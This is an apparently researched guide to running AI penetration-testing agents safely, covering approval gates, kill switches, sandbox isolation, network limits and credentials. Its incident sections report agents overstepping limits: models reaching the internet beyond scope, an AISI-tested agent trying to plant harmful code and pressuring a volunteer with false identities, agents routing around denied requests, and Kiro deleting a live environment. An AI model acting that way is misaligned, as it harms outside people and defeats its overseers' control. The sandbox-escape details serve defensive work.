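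Anthropic sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about their surroundings. This explanation fits the third case best. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after it had identified the information as false, and Anthropic says that how far Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour. The newest model behaved best, but each model faced a different scenario, so this is weak evidence that newer models are safer.

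#### The AISI case

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to press a real volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

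Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These aren't reliable rates for either model, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and public instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort.

AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had not told them to use that access only for this purpose, or not to deceive people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, an error in the task also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the intended scope. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs without the error, so it only partly explains their behaviour.

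The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run, require a reason for any internet access, and check that each task is solvable by the intended route.

#### What an operator can take from them

Neither Anthropic nor AISI had given the agents a full written scope, so the incidents don't show how well a clear one would have worked. Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. An operator should write one, but a network limit would have protected the outside organisations without relying on the models to comply.

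Before the run starts, the operator should also check that the limit works by trying to open an unrelated website from the worker's own environment. If the site loads, the agent can reach it too. A diagram or a supplier's assurance isn't enough, as Anthropic's misunderstanding shows.

An agent allowed to download from a site may also be able to post there. AISI's agents had internet access only so that they could fetch tools, but they used a public code-sharing site to contact people. An operator can download the tools beforehand and leave such sites off the allowlist.

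The wording of the goal may also affect whether an agent stays within scope. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions. A real client's system may have no weakness the agent can exploit, so the operator should tell the agent that "no weakness found within scope" is an acceptable result.

Accenture's head of cybersecurity, Harpreet Sidhu, wants a stricter arrangement for frontier models, with tests run on hardware that has no physical connection to the internet (Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). This is practical for a laboratory that runs both the model and the target on its own machines, but it can't work for a test of a live website or with a model on a provider's servers.

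### Which actions should wait for a person?

An approval gate is useful where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a common design (2026): the software blocks some actions outright, lets low-risk ones through, and sends everything else to a person. For an authorised test of a live web shop, the sorting might look like this:

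| Action | Handling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read public pages slowly | Automatic | Has little effect on the shop |
| Log in with the client's test account | Automatic | The client has already agreed |
| Use a password that the agent found | Ask | It may belong to a real person or open another system |
| Open a real customer's record | Ask | Nobody can undo the disclosure |
| Test a newly discovered server | Ask | It may belong to someone else |
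| Delete data, overload the shop or contact its staff | Block, unless the agreement permits it | The harm may be permanent or fall on people |

OWASP bases its approval requirements on an action's impact. It suggests a response within 15 minutes for medium-impact actions and 30 minutes for high-impact ones. Critical actions need a senior person's approval and real-time confirmation from an operator. Under its standard, a request that times out has to end in a safe default, so in practice the agent should treat a lack of response as a refusal.

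A refusal should cover the purpose of an action as well as the action itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another path after someone denies a request. Some participants also found that agents did more than the participants had asked, while staying inside the permitted workspace. If someone refuses to let the agent open a customer's record in the shop, the agent may look for the same record in a backup. The person should therefore rule out reading customer records by any route, and the framework should pause the task after several refusals.

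#### What constant requests do to attention

The best data on how people handle approval requests comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a clearly dangerous command.

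Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the checker missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells the checker, and the testers had no real project to lose. A professional responsible for a client's systems might be more careful. But the drop over time should concern anyone who plans to approve every command in a ten-hour test.

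The checker may not transfer easily to penetration testing either, because it looks for actions that are destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and a lot of legitimate testing involves such actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the user's instructions were ambiguous. An operator would need to give such a checker the client's scope and try it on a practice target.

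Approval requests that give too little information make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the consequences clear. A short command that runs a script looks routine even if the script is harmful. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in products still show only a raw command on a single line.

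A better request would show which system the action affects, who owns it, what will change and whether anyone can reverse it. Fewer requests would help too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, though they may also have more reasons to dislike a plan. A tester could approve a plan for each phase of the test and require separate approval for the few actions in it that could do lasting harm.

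As the case of ARTEX showed, operators should test a gate before they rely on it.

### How a person stops a run

OWASP describes a kill switch with two phases. Within 5 seconds, the framework stops starting new actions but lets current requests finish, so the agent can avoid leaving a change half made. Within 60 seconds, it cuts all connections and cleans up, whether or not the agent responds.

More than one person should be able to use the switch, and the client should have a phone number that someone answers throughout the test. The team should try the switch on a practice target with several workers active and check that traffic stops. If the framework crashes or freezes, the operator needs another way to cut the connection, such as shutting down the server that runs the workers.

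The test should stop automatically in some cases. OWASP suggests checking critical systems every 30 seconds and ending the test after five failed checks in a row, which takes at least two minutes from the first failure. It suggests checking other live systems every 60 seconds, so the same rule would take at least four minutes. That may be too slow for a busy shop, and a client can ask for a shorter interval. OWASP also recommends a separate watchdog system that alerts the tester and the client if it loses contact with the test platform for five minutes.

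Stopping the agent doesn't undo its changes, and a program it started on the client's server may still be running. The operator should compare the log with the state of the systems and undo each change before anyone restarts the test. If the agent reached a third party's systems, the operator should save the logs and promptly tell the client and the third party.

### Should an agent ever run without approvals?

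One argument for full autonomy is speed. Some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours. If a tester's agent made ten medium-impact requests one after another, and each took the full 15 minutes that OWASP allows, it would spend two and a half hours waiting. Autonomous agents can also test more systems more often. Kaplan (2026), who runs the penetration testing company Synack, makes that case in *Agentic AI Pen Testing* but still wants people to provide certainty.

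Anthropic's experiment can also be used to argue against human approval gates. If people approve most dangerous commands anyway, a gate may slow the test and give the client false confidence. It also lets the firm blame a reviewer for an approval that was never a real decision. On this view, strict technical limits and an automated checker protect the client better than a tired reviewer does.

This is a good argument against asking about every command, but a much weaker one against asking a few well-explained questions, which the experiment didn't test. A professional tester also knows things that the checker can't, such as whether the shop's biggest sale of the year starts tomorrow. If it's unclear who owns a server, somebody has to call the client. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

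Responsibility also stays with people. Kafetz, in *Autonomous Penetration Testing Agents, AWS Security Agent, and the Compliance Question*, argues that agents are improving quickly but that compliance and assurance still depend on context. Kafetz works for a testing company and has an interest in that conclusion, but the law is unsettled, which supports it. A firm that can show who approved a risky action, and why, will be in a better position than one that can show only that its agent chose it.

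An agent's autonomy should depend mostly on the target. An agent can run without approvals on a disposable copy of a system, with invented data and no route to anything else, because the worst result is that someone has to rebuild the copy. Even a very reliable agent should need approval before it risks interrupting a service on a hospital's live network.

An operator can still leave an agent running overnight on many live systems. The agent can search and collect evidence within strict limits, queue any action that needs consent, and work on other leads until a tester reads the queue in the morning.

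## What isolation, permissions and credentials should the agent have?

An agent running unattended overnight can damage only what its environment lets it reach. The operator sets those limits before the run by choosing where the agent executes commands, which addresses it can contact, which accounts and keys it can use, and who receives the data.

### Where the commands run

A container shares the host computer's operating system kernel, so a hostile program inside it may need only one flaw in that kernel to take over the whole computer. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program inside one would also have to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

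| Place | What protects the tester's other work | Main weakness | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester's everyday computer | Almost nothing, since the agent has the tester's own permissions | Email, saved passwords and other clients' files are within reach | None, unless the target is harmless and the agent only gives advice |
| Container | A separate view of files, programs and network | Shared kernel, and one careless setting can cancel the protection | Practice targets, or as a layer inside a virtual machine |
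| Virtual machine | Its own kernel | Shared folders and network links to the real computer | Most tests by one person |
| Separate disposable host | A different computer with nothing else on it | Keys left on it, and routes from it to other networks | Live client networks, and teams that share a framework |

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates virtual machines among the strongest isolation options if the operator sets them up correctly, and calls the strength of containers "setup dependent". Virtual machines use more of the computer's resources, but start-up time is no longer a good reason to avoid them, because Firecracker, a program for running lightweight virtual machines, starts one in under an eighth of a second.

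gVisor is a middle option that handles most of a container's kernel requests itself, so hostile code has less contact with the real kernel. It barely slows down calculations, but Anthropic warns that work which constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. An agent that scans a large body of source code might become too slow to be useful.

For most tests, a virtual machine that the tester deletes afterwards is enough. Containers are still useful inside it because they come with the tools installed and are easy to reset between tasks.

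### What cancels a container's protection

Programs control Docker through a connection called the Docker socket. A program with access to this socket can create a container that has access to the whole host computer. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, sharing the host's socket with an agent's container would therefore give the agent full access to the operator's environment.

It is easy to share the Docker socket with an agent by mistake. AI-Jail, a tool for confining agents, shared it automatically until a user reported the problem in July 2026. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) announced a version that shares the socket only if the user turns sharing on.

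Shared folders can also let hostile code out of the container, though more slowly. If the agent can write to a folder on the tester's computer, it can change files that the computer will run later. Docker's examples include build files, editor settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code. Hooks don't show up in the usual list of changes, so the tester could miss hostile code that runs on their computer days after the container has gone.

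An agent can't change the files in a read-only folder, but it can still read all of them. Source code folders often contain passwords, cloud keys and private certificates, and Anthropic suggests giving the agent copies of only the files it needs. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* gives similar advice, noting that every extra folder increases what an agent can read or change.

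Giving an agent administrator rights is riskier in a container than in a virtual machine. In a container, these rights give hostile code more ways to attack the kernel that the container shares with the host computer. Running the container in "privileged" mode as well removes most of the barriers between it and the host. Docker's sandbox product gives the agent administrator rights inside a virtual machine and relies on the hypervisor to contain it.

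Anthropic's example of a hardened container removes all special privileges, runs as an ordinary user and limits memory and the number of processes. A penetration-testing agent can't use that configuration unchanged, because some scanners need permission to build their own network packets. Strix grants its container this permission for Nmap. An operator should likewise add individual permissions when a tool fails without them, and avoid privileged mode.

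Network settings can also undo the isolation. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-20964*, the general-purpose agent OpenClaw accepted dangerous container settings without checking them before version 2026.2.15. One was host networking, in which a container uses the computer's own network connection. A worker with that setting could reach services meant only for the local computer, possibly including the framework's console.

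Tools connected to the agent may also run outside its virtual machine. Docker notes that local MCP servers registered through its gateway run on the host computer, not in the agent's virtual machine. Connecting a file-reading tool this way gives the agent access to files that the virtual machine was supposed to keep from it.

### What four frameworks do by default

The table below draws on the projects' documentation from April to September 2026, so later versions may differ.

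| Framework | Where commands run | Default that needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| PentAGI | In worker containers | The main service runs as root because it controls Docker |
| Strix | In a container that Strix removes after the scan | Open internet access, and write access to any local code folder given as a target |
| CAI | Directly on the computer where the tester installs it | The agent has the tester's permissions, and API keys sit in a settings file |
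| PentestGPT | On the computer or in the environment where the tester starts it | The coding agent that does the work has full access |

VXControl says PentAGI's main service can run without root if it connects to Docker over the network instead of through the local socket. It also recommends a separate server for the workers. PentAGI's *Distributed setup* adds an encrypted connection and a firewall between the two servers, and keeps the console and database on the first.

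The second server is still easy to compromise, because the Docker service that workers can use there runs in privileged mode. An operator should keep nothing else on that server and rebuild it between clients. The guide's example firewall rule also opens about 2,000 of the server's ports to every address. Only the networks under test need access to those ports, so the operator should limit the rule to those networks.

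A reported flaw in PentAGI is another reason to keep the workers on a separate server. OSV's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026) records a weakness in the part of PentAGI that controls Docker. The weakness affects the sandbox in versions up to 2.1.0, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026) rates it as medium severity. In mid-July the project had not yet accepted a proposed fix, so operators should check whether their version includes a fix.

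Strix doesn't need a local folder if the target is a website. If the operator supplies a folder, Strix warns that the agent edits the real files, and advises saving a version first. Supplying a separate copy is safer because the agent can then change only that copy.

Security is a better reason to run CAI in Docker than access to the Kali Linux tools that some of its agents expect, although CAI offers the option mainly for those tools. GCVE's *Cybersecurity Ai* lists a critical flaw in CAI versions up to 0.5.9. Crafted input could make the tool that logs in to other computers run unintended commands. Without Docker, those commands would run on the tester's own computer. No fix existed when the record appeared in December 2025, so an operator should confirm that the installed version has one.

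PentestGPT's *Docker runtime status* (2026) states that the agent has full access, so the container or dedicated computer is the only security boundary. It tells operators to keep home folders, unrelated code and host sockets out of that environment, and to provide network routes only to authorised targets.

However, PentestGPT's container command didn't work on 12 July. The developers had set it to stop with an error because the container image lacked the current agent, but the main project page still presented the command as a normal way to run a test. A tester who saw the error and ran PentestGPT directly on a laptop instead would have given the agent full access to the laptop. Installing PentestGPT in a fresh virtual machine avoids this.

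### Network limits

The framework has to reach the model provider, and the worker has to reach the target. Egress control works best when they use separate network paths. If the worker's only route leads to the target, a hijacked worker can't send stolen data out through the model service. PentAGI's two-server design suits this because the main server makes the model calls.

PentestGPT's parts are harder to separate because the same coding agent contacts the model and runs the commands. The operator can instead use a proxy, a program outside the agent's environment that forwards only permitted requests. Anthropic describes a container whose only network connection is to a proxy, which checks each destination, adds any key the request needs and records the traffic.

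There are two practical problems to plan for:

- **Programs that ignore the proxy.** Some tools connect directly whatever their settings. A firewall has to block every connection that doesn't go through the proxy.
- **Disguised destinations.** A proxy that reads only the stated name of an encrypted site may let traffic through to a different one. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic offers more protection but takes more work to set up.

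Sandboxes made for coding agents may also interfere with the test. Docker's sandbox blocks the messages that "ping" uses and, by default, UDP, a basic method of sending network data, so some scanners would report that a working server was down. For testing network services, an ordinary virtual machine with firewall rules for each permitted address is usually better.

The worker should have no route to the tester's office network, including any file servers, printers and colleagues' computers. A virtual machine on an office laptop can often reach all of these unless the tester blocks access. A rented server avoids the office network, but many cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address that can give programs on the server credentials for the customer's cloud account. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends blocking the metadata service unless the task needs it.

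If the target is a client's internal network, the worker has to be inside that network. The firewall should then allow traffic only with the machines in scope, plus one connection back to the framework.

The operator should install all tools before applying these limits, then test the limits from the worker's environment. The worker should be able to reach the target, but not an unrelated website or a machine on the office network. This check would have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations.

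### Accounts with the fewest rights

The agent should use accounts made for the test, with no more rights than the test requires. To find out whether customers can see each other's orders, it needs two ordinary customer accounts and no administrator account. If the administration pages are in scope too, the operator can test them in a separate run on a copy of the system.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an outage caused by excessive permissions. An Amazon engineer asked Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a bug. Kiro had the same operator-level access as the engineer and deleted the live environment to rebuild it, which took down a cost-reporting service for 13 hours in one of Amazon's mainland China cloud regions. Docker sells a product meant to prevent such accidents and is retelling another company's incident, so its explanation may be incomplete. But if Kiro's account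 had lacked permission to delete the environment, this outage would not have happened, whatever the agent tried.

Strix lets the operator choose which tools on an MCP server the agent may call, but it doesn't identify which ones are read-only. If the agent needs to query a database, the operator should limit the list of tools and also give the connection a read-only database account.

### Keys and passwords

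The Hacker News reported that in the November tests of ARTEX, hostile code ran in the same container as the operator's passwords and keys. A proxy can prevent such code from stealing keys. The agent sends each request without a key, and the proxy adds the key on the way to the provider. A hijacked agent could still misuse the service while connected, but it couldn't steal the key and use it later.

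By default, programs in Docker's sandboxes can log in to other machines with the user's private keys, which stay on the host computer. A hostile program in the sandbox could therefore misuse the keys without being able to read them. A tester should switch this feature off unless the test requires it.

Passwords for the target are harder to hide, since a worker usually has to enter them. Strix's documentation shows test logins in the instructions, which become part of the prompt, so the model provider receives them. It also warns against putting secrets in files that Strix copies to the sandbox, because code from the target may be able to read them. The practical solution is a password that gives access only to invented data and stops working when the test ends.

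PentAGI's access tokens, which let other programs send it commands, can last from one minute to three years. Each token has all the rights of the user who created it. For a one-week test, the operator should create the token from an account with limited rights and set it to expire when the week ends.

When a tester logs in to Claude or Codex through the PentestGPT container, the login is saved in storage that outlives the container. For Claude, this storage holds a long-lived token. PentestGPT's normal shutdown command keeps the storage so that the tester doesn't have to log in again, and a separate command deletes it. The developers tell operators to protect the stored credentials "like a logged-in workstation".

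A tester who removes the container after each job may therefore start the next client's test with the same token, believing that nothing remains from the last one. If a hostile target stole the token during the first test, the thief could still use it during the second. Deleting the storage removes only the local copy, so the tester also has to revoke the token with the provider to stop any other copies from working.

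Each client should get a new environment with its own keys, storage and logs. The flaw in BaaRai ARTEX showed that when clients share an environment, one client's compromised system can harm the others. Separate keys also make it easier to split the bill by client, and let the operator cancel one client's access without stopping the other tests.

At the end of a test, the operator should revoke the keys before deleting the environment, because deleting it first may erase the record of which keys it contained.

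### Who receives the client's data

In a successful test, the agent may send customer records and passwords to the model provider. The client should know how long the provider keeps this data and whether it uses the data for training. The terms can differ between a personal subscription and a business account with the same provider, so testers should check those for the account they will use.

The data may go to more recipients than the client expects. Strix's recommended model is GLM-5.3 through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model providers, so both OpenRouter and the company running the model receive the data. Strix can also use an outside search service and a separate model to recognise duplicate findings. PentAGI supports several search engines, and a search for an error message could reveal a client's name or the software it uses.

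Strix, like PentestGPT, sends usage data (telemetry) to its developers by default. Telemetry is separate from the model traffic, so choosing a different model doesn't stop it. The simplest policy is to switch it off in the standard set-up for every client and block it with the egress rules as well.

The detailed logs a tester needs as evidence would also be useful to anyone who stole them. Strix writes a full record of each run to the tester's disk. PentestGPT's developers warn that its traces and saved state are sensitive, and PentAGI's optional monitoring tools can create further copies. The operator should keep logs out of the worker's reach, encrypt them, and agree a deletion date with the client. Deleting the worker's environment also deletes any copies left in it.

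#### What a local model changes

A local model keeps prompts in-house, but search queries, telemetry and remote monitoring data can still go to outside services. A hostile target can still hijack the agent, so it needs the same isolation as an agent that uses a hosted model.

The makers of Strix and PentAGI disagree about how much ability a tester gives up by using a local model. Strix's documentation says that most local models struggle with its tasks, especially those with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and recommends them only when privacy is the absolute priority. VXControl, which makes PentAGI, considers a 27-billion-parameter model good enough for serious work if the operator turns on planning and supervision. It reports running more than 12 tests at once on four high-end graphics cards. Neither maker gives results for local and current closed models on the same targets, so a tester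 would have to compare them on a practice system.

When a local model fails, it can also look as if the agent simply found no weaknesses. According to Strix, Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, may by default leave too little room for the agent's long instructions. This cuts off the tool descriptions, so the agent can't run the tools properly. A short test question may still work, so before relying on a local model, the tester should run the full framework against a practice target with a known weakness and confirm that the agent finds it.

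### Limits on speed and spending

Strix has no spending limit unless the operator sets one. If there is a limit, Strix stops its sub-agents at 90% of the budget, which leaves the main agent enough to write the report. In interactive mode, a run that reaches the limit pauses, but any message from the operator resumes it and adds the original amount to the limit. For example, if a run pauses at a $25 limit, sending even a quick question raises the limit to $50.

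Strix checks the cost after each model response and sometimes estimates it, so the final bill can exceed its spending limit. A second limit set with the model provider is more reliable because it still applies if someone steals the API key or the framework miscounts.

Spending limits don't protect the target from overload, because a cheap model can send requests quickly and one command can start a scan that sends thousands. The operator should set a maximum request rate in each tool and, where possible, enforce a total in the firewall or proxy, since ten workers limited to five requests a second each could still send 50 a second. A sensible starting rate is well below what the client expects the system to handle, and the operator can then raise it while somebody watches response times.

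### Backups and replicas

Before the agent starts, the client should make a backup and restore it somewhere else to check that it works. The agent's accounts must not have permission to delete or overwrite the backup. A backup can recover lost records, but it can't undo a data leak or an outage.

Risky tests are better run on a replica first. A staging copy, which many companies already use to try out new software, is often enough. It should run on a separate server, since a test on a copy that shares a database with the live system could bring both down.

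A research framework from the University of Salerno builds a replica automatically for one dangerous class of weakness. As Andreucci and Castiglione (2026), in *Automation-Exploit*, explain, an attack on a memory-corruption flaw makes a program mishandle its own memory, and a small error in the attack can crash the program. Their design, published in April 2026, works like this:

1. The agents look for a copy of the vulnerable program on the target.
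2. If they obtain it, the framework builds a "digital twin", an isolated replica with matching software libraries.
3. The agents try the attack on the twin. After each crash, the framework reports what went wrong and the agents correct the attack.
4. Once the attack works reliably there, the framework makes a single attempt on the real target.

Andreucci and Castiglione tested the framework in eight scenarios, three of which involved memory corruption. Of those three, nine crashes occurred on the twin over three runs of one scenario, five over two runs of another, and none over three runs of the last. Each crash could have interrupted a real service, so the results support trying such attacks on a twin first.

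Building the twins took 29.5 minutes, or 2.9% of the total time for all eight scenarios. Only the three memory-corruption scenarios needed a twin. If all 29.5 minutes went to those three, building the twins took about 8% of their time, which is still little time to spend to avoid a crash.

The evidence is limited because the targets were isolated laboratory machines without real users, there were few runs, and no comparison group attacked the same targets without a twin. The method also needs the program file. If the agents can't find it, there is no twin, and the operator still has to decide whether to risk attacking the real system.

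A twin also copies only one program, without the traffic and connected services around it, so an attack that works on the twin may still disrupt the live system. For an authorised test, the client can supply the program, which is safer than having an agent extract it from a live server. The tester can build the twin without a special framework.

### A worked set-up: the staging shop

Suppose a company with eight employees sells bicycle parts online. Its only developer, Mina, wants to test the shop with Strix. The owner has agreed to the scope in writing, and the hosting company allows the test.

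1. **Prepare the target.** Mina puts a staging copy of the shop on its own rented server and fills it with invented customers and orders. She replaces the live payment and email keys with test ones. If she forgot this step, the agent might charge a real card or email a real customer. She saves a snapshot, a copy of the whole server that she can restore in minutes.
2. **Create the accounts.** She makes two customer accounts and one staff account that can view orders but not refund them. All three have new passwords and exist only on the staging server.
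3. **Build the environment.** Mina creates a virtual machine on a spare computer and installs Strix there. Strix needs control of Docker, which she can accept because the virtual machine contains nothing else. She shares no folders with it and gives Strix the shop's address as the target, without the source code.
4. **Set the network rules.** After installation, the firewall permits connections to the staging shop and the model provider only. She tries the office file server and a news site from inside a Strix container, and neither opens. The staging shop does.
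5. **Limit the cost and the data.** She creates a new model key that expires in three days and has a $40 limit with the provider. Strix gets a $25 limit of its own. She switches off telemetry and doesn't connect a search service.
6. **Start slowly.** Mina plants one known weakness and runs a short scan while watching the server. Strix finds the weakness, and pages still load normally. She then raises the request rate a little and starts the full test.
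7. **Check and close.** The next morning she reproduces each finding by hand. She saves the evidence in encrypted storage, cancels the key, deletes the accounts and then deletes the virtual machine. After fixing the shop, she restores the snapshot, applies the fixes to it and repeats the relevant tests with new passwords and a new key.

Suppose an intruder had planted a hostile file in the shop's code before Mina copied it, and used it to take over the worker during the night. Mina would lose the night's work. The attacker could read the orders, but these are invented, so no real customer's details would be exposed. The attacker could also use three temporary accounts and perhaps break out of the container to steal the model key, but the provider's limit would keep the bill to about $40. The firewall would block connections to the office and to most outside addresses, although the attacker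 might still send data through the model provider.

The live shop may have an old page or a firewall setting that the staging copy lacks, so a clean result on staging doesn't prove that the live shop is secure. Mina can compare the two servers' settings and then run a short, slow test on the live shop during a quiet period. She should make a fresh backup first, stay present during the test and require approval for any action that touches customer data.

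### Checklist before and after a test

In the last column, "incident" means the failure, or one very like it, has happened outside a test lab. "Demonstration" means researchers have produced or reported it without known victims. "General practice" means the advice comes from ordinary security work.

| What to do | Failure it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use a virtual machine or a separate host | A hijacked agent reads the tester's own files | Demonstration: CAI and ARTEX takeovers |
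| Keep the Docker socket and writable shared folders away from the worker | The worker takes control of the host computer | Demonstration: AI-Jail and OpenClaw flaws |
| Permit only the necessary addresses, then test the block | The agent attacks a stranger's system | Incident: Anthropic's evaluations |
| Remove routes to the office network and cloud metadata | An attacker goes from the worker to the tester's other systems | General practice |
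| Keep the console off the public internet | A stranger reads the findings or directs the agent | Incident: open Cairn panels |
| Give test accounts the fewest rights needed | The agent deletes or changes a live system | Incident: Amazon's Kiro outage |
| Keep model and console keys outside the worker's container | A hostile target steals them | Demonstration: ARTEX tests |
| Give keys an early expiry date and a spending limit | A thief runs up a large bill | Incident: theft of AI credentials with ARTEX |
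| Build a new environment for each client | One client's system exposes another client's data | Demonstration: BaaRai ARTEX flaw |
| Agree on data recipients, and switch off telemetry | The tester breaks a confidentiality agreement | General practice |
| Store logs outside the worker and set a deletion date | An attacker alters the evidence, or old records leak | General practice |
| Limit the total request rate | The test slows or stops the service | General practice |
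| Make a backup and try restoring it | The client loses data permanently | General practice |
| Run risky tests on a replica first | A failed attack crashes the live service | Demonstration: digital-twin study |
| Revoke keys and accounts, then delete the environment | A forgotten login continues to work | General practice |
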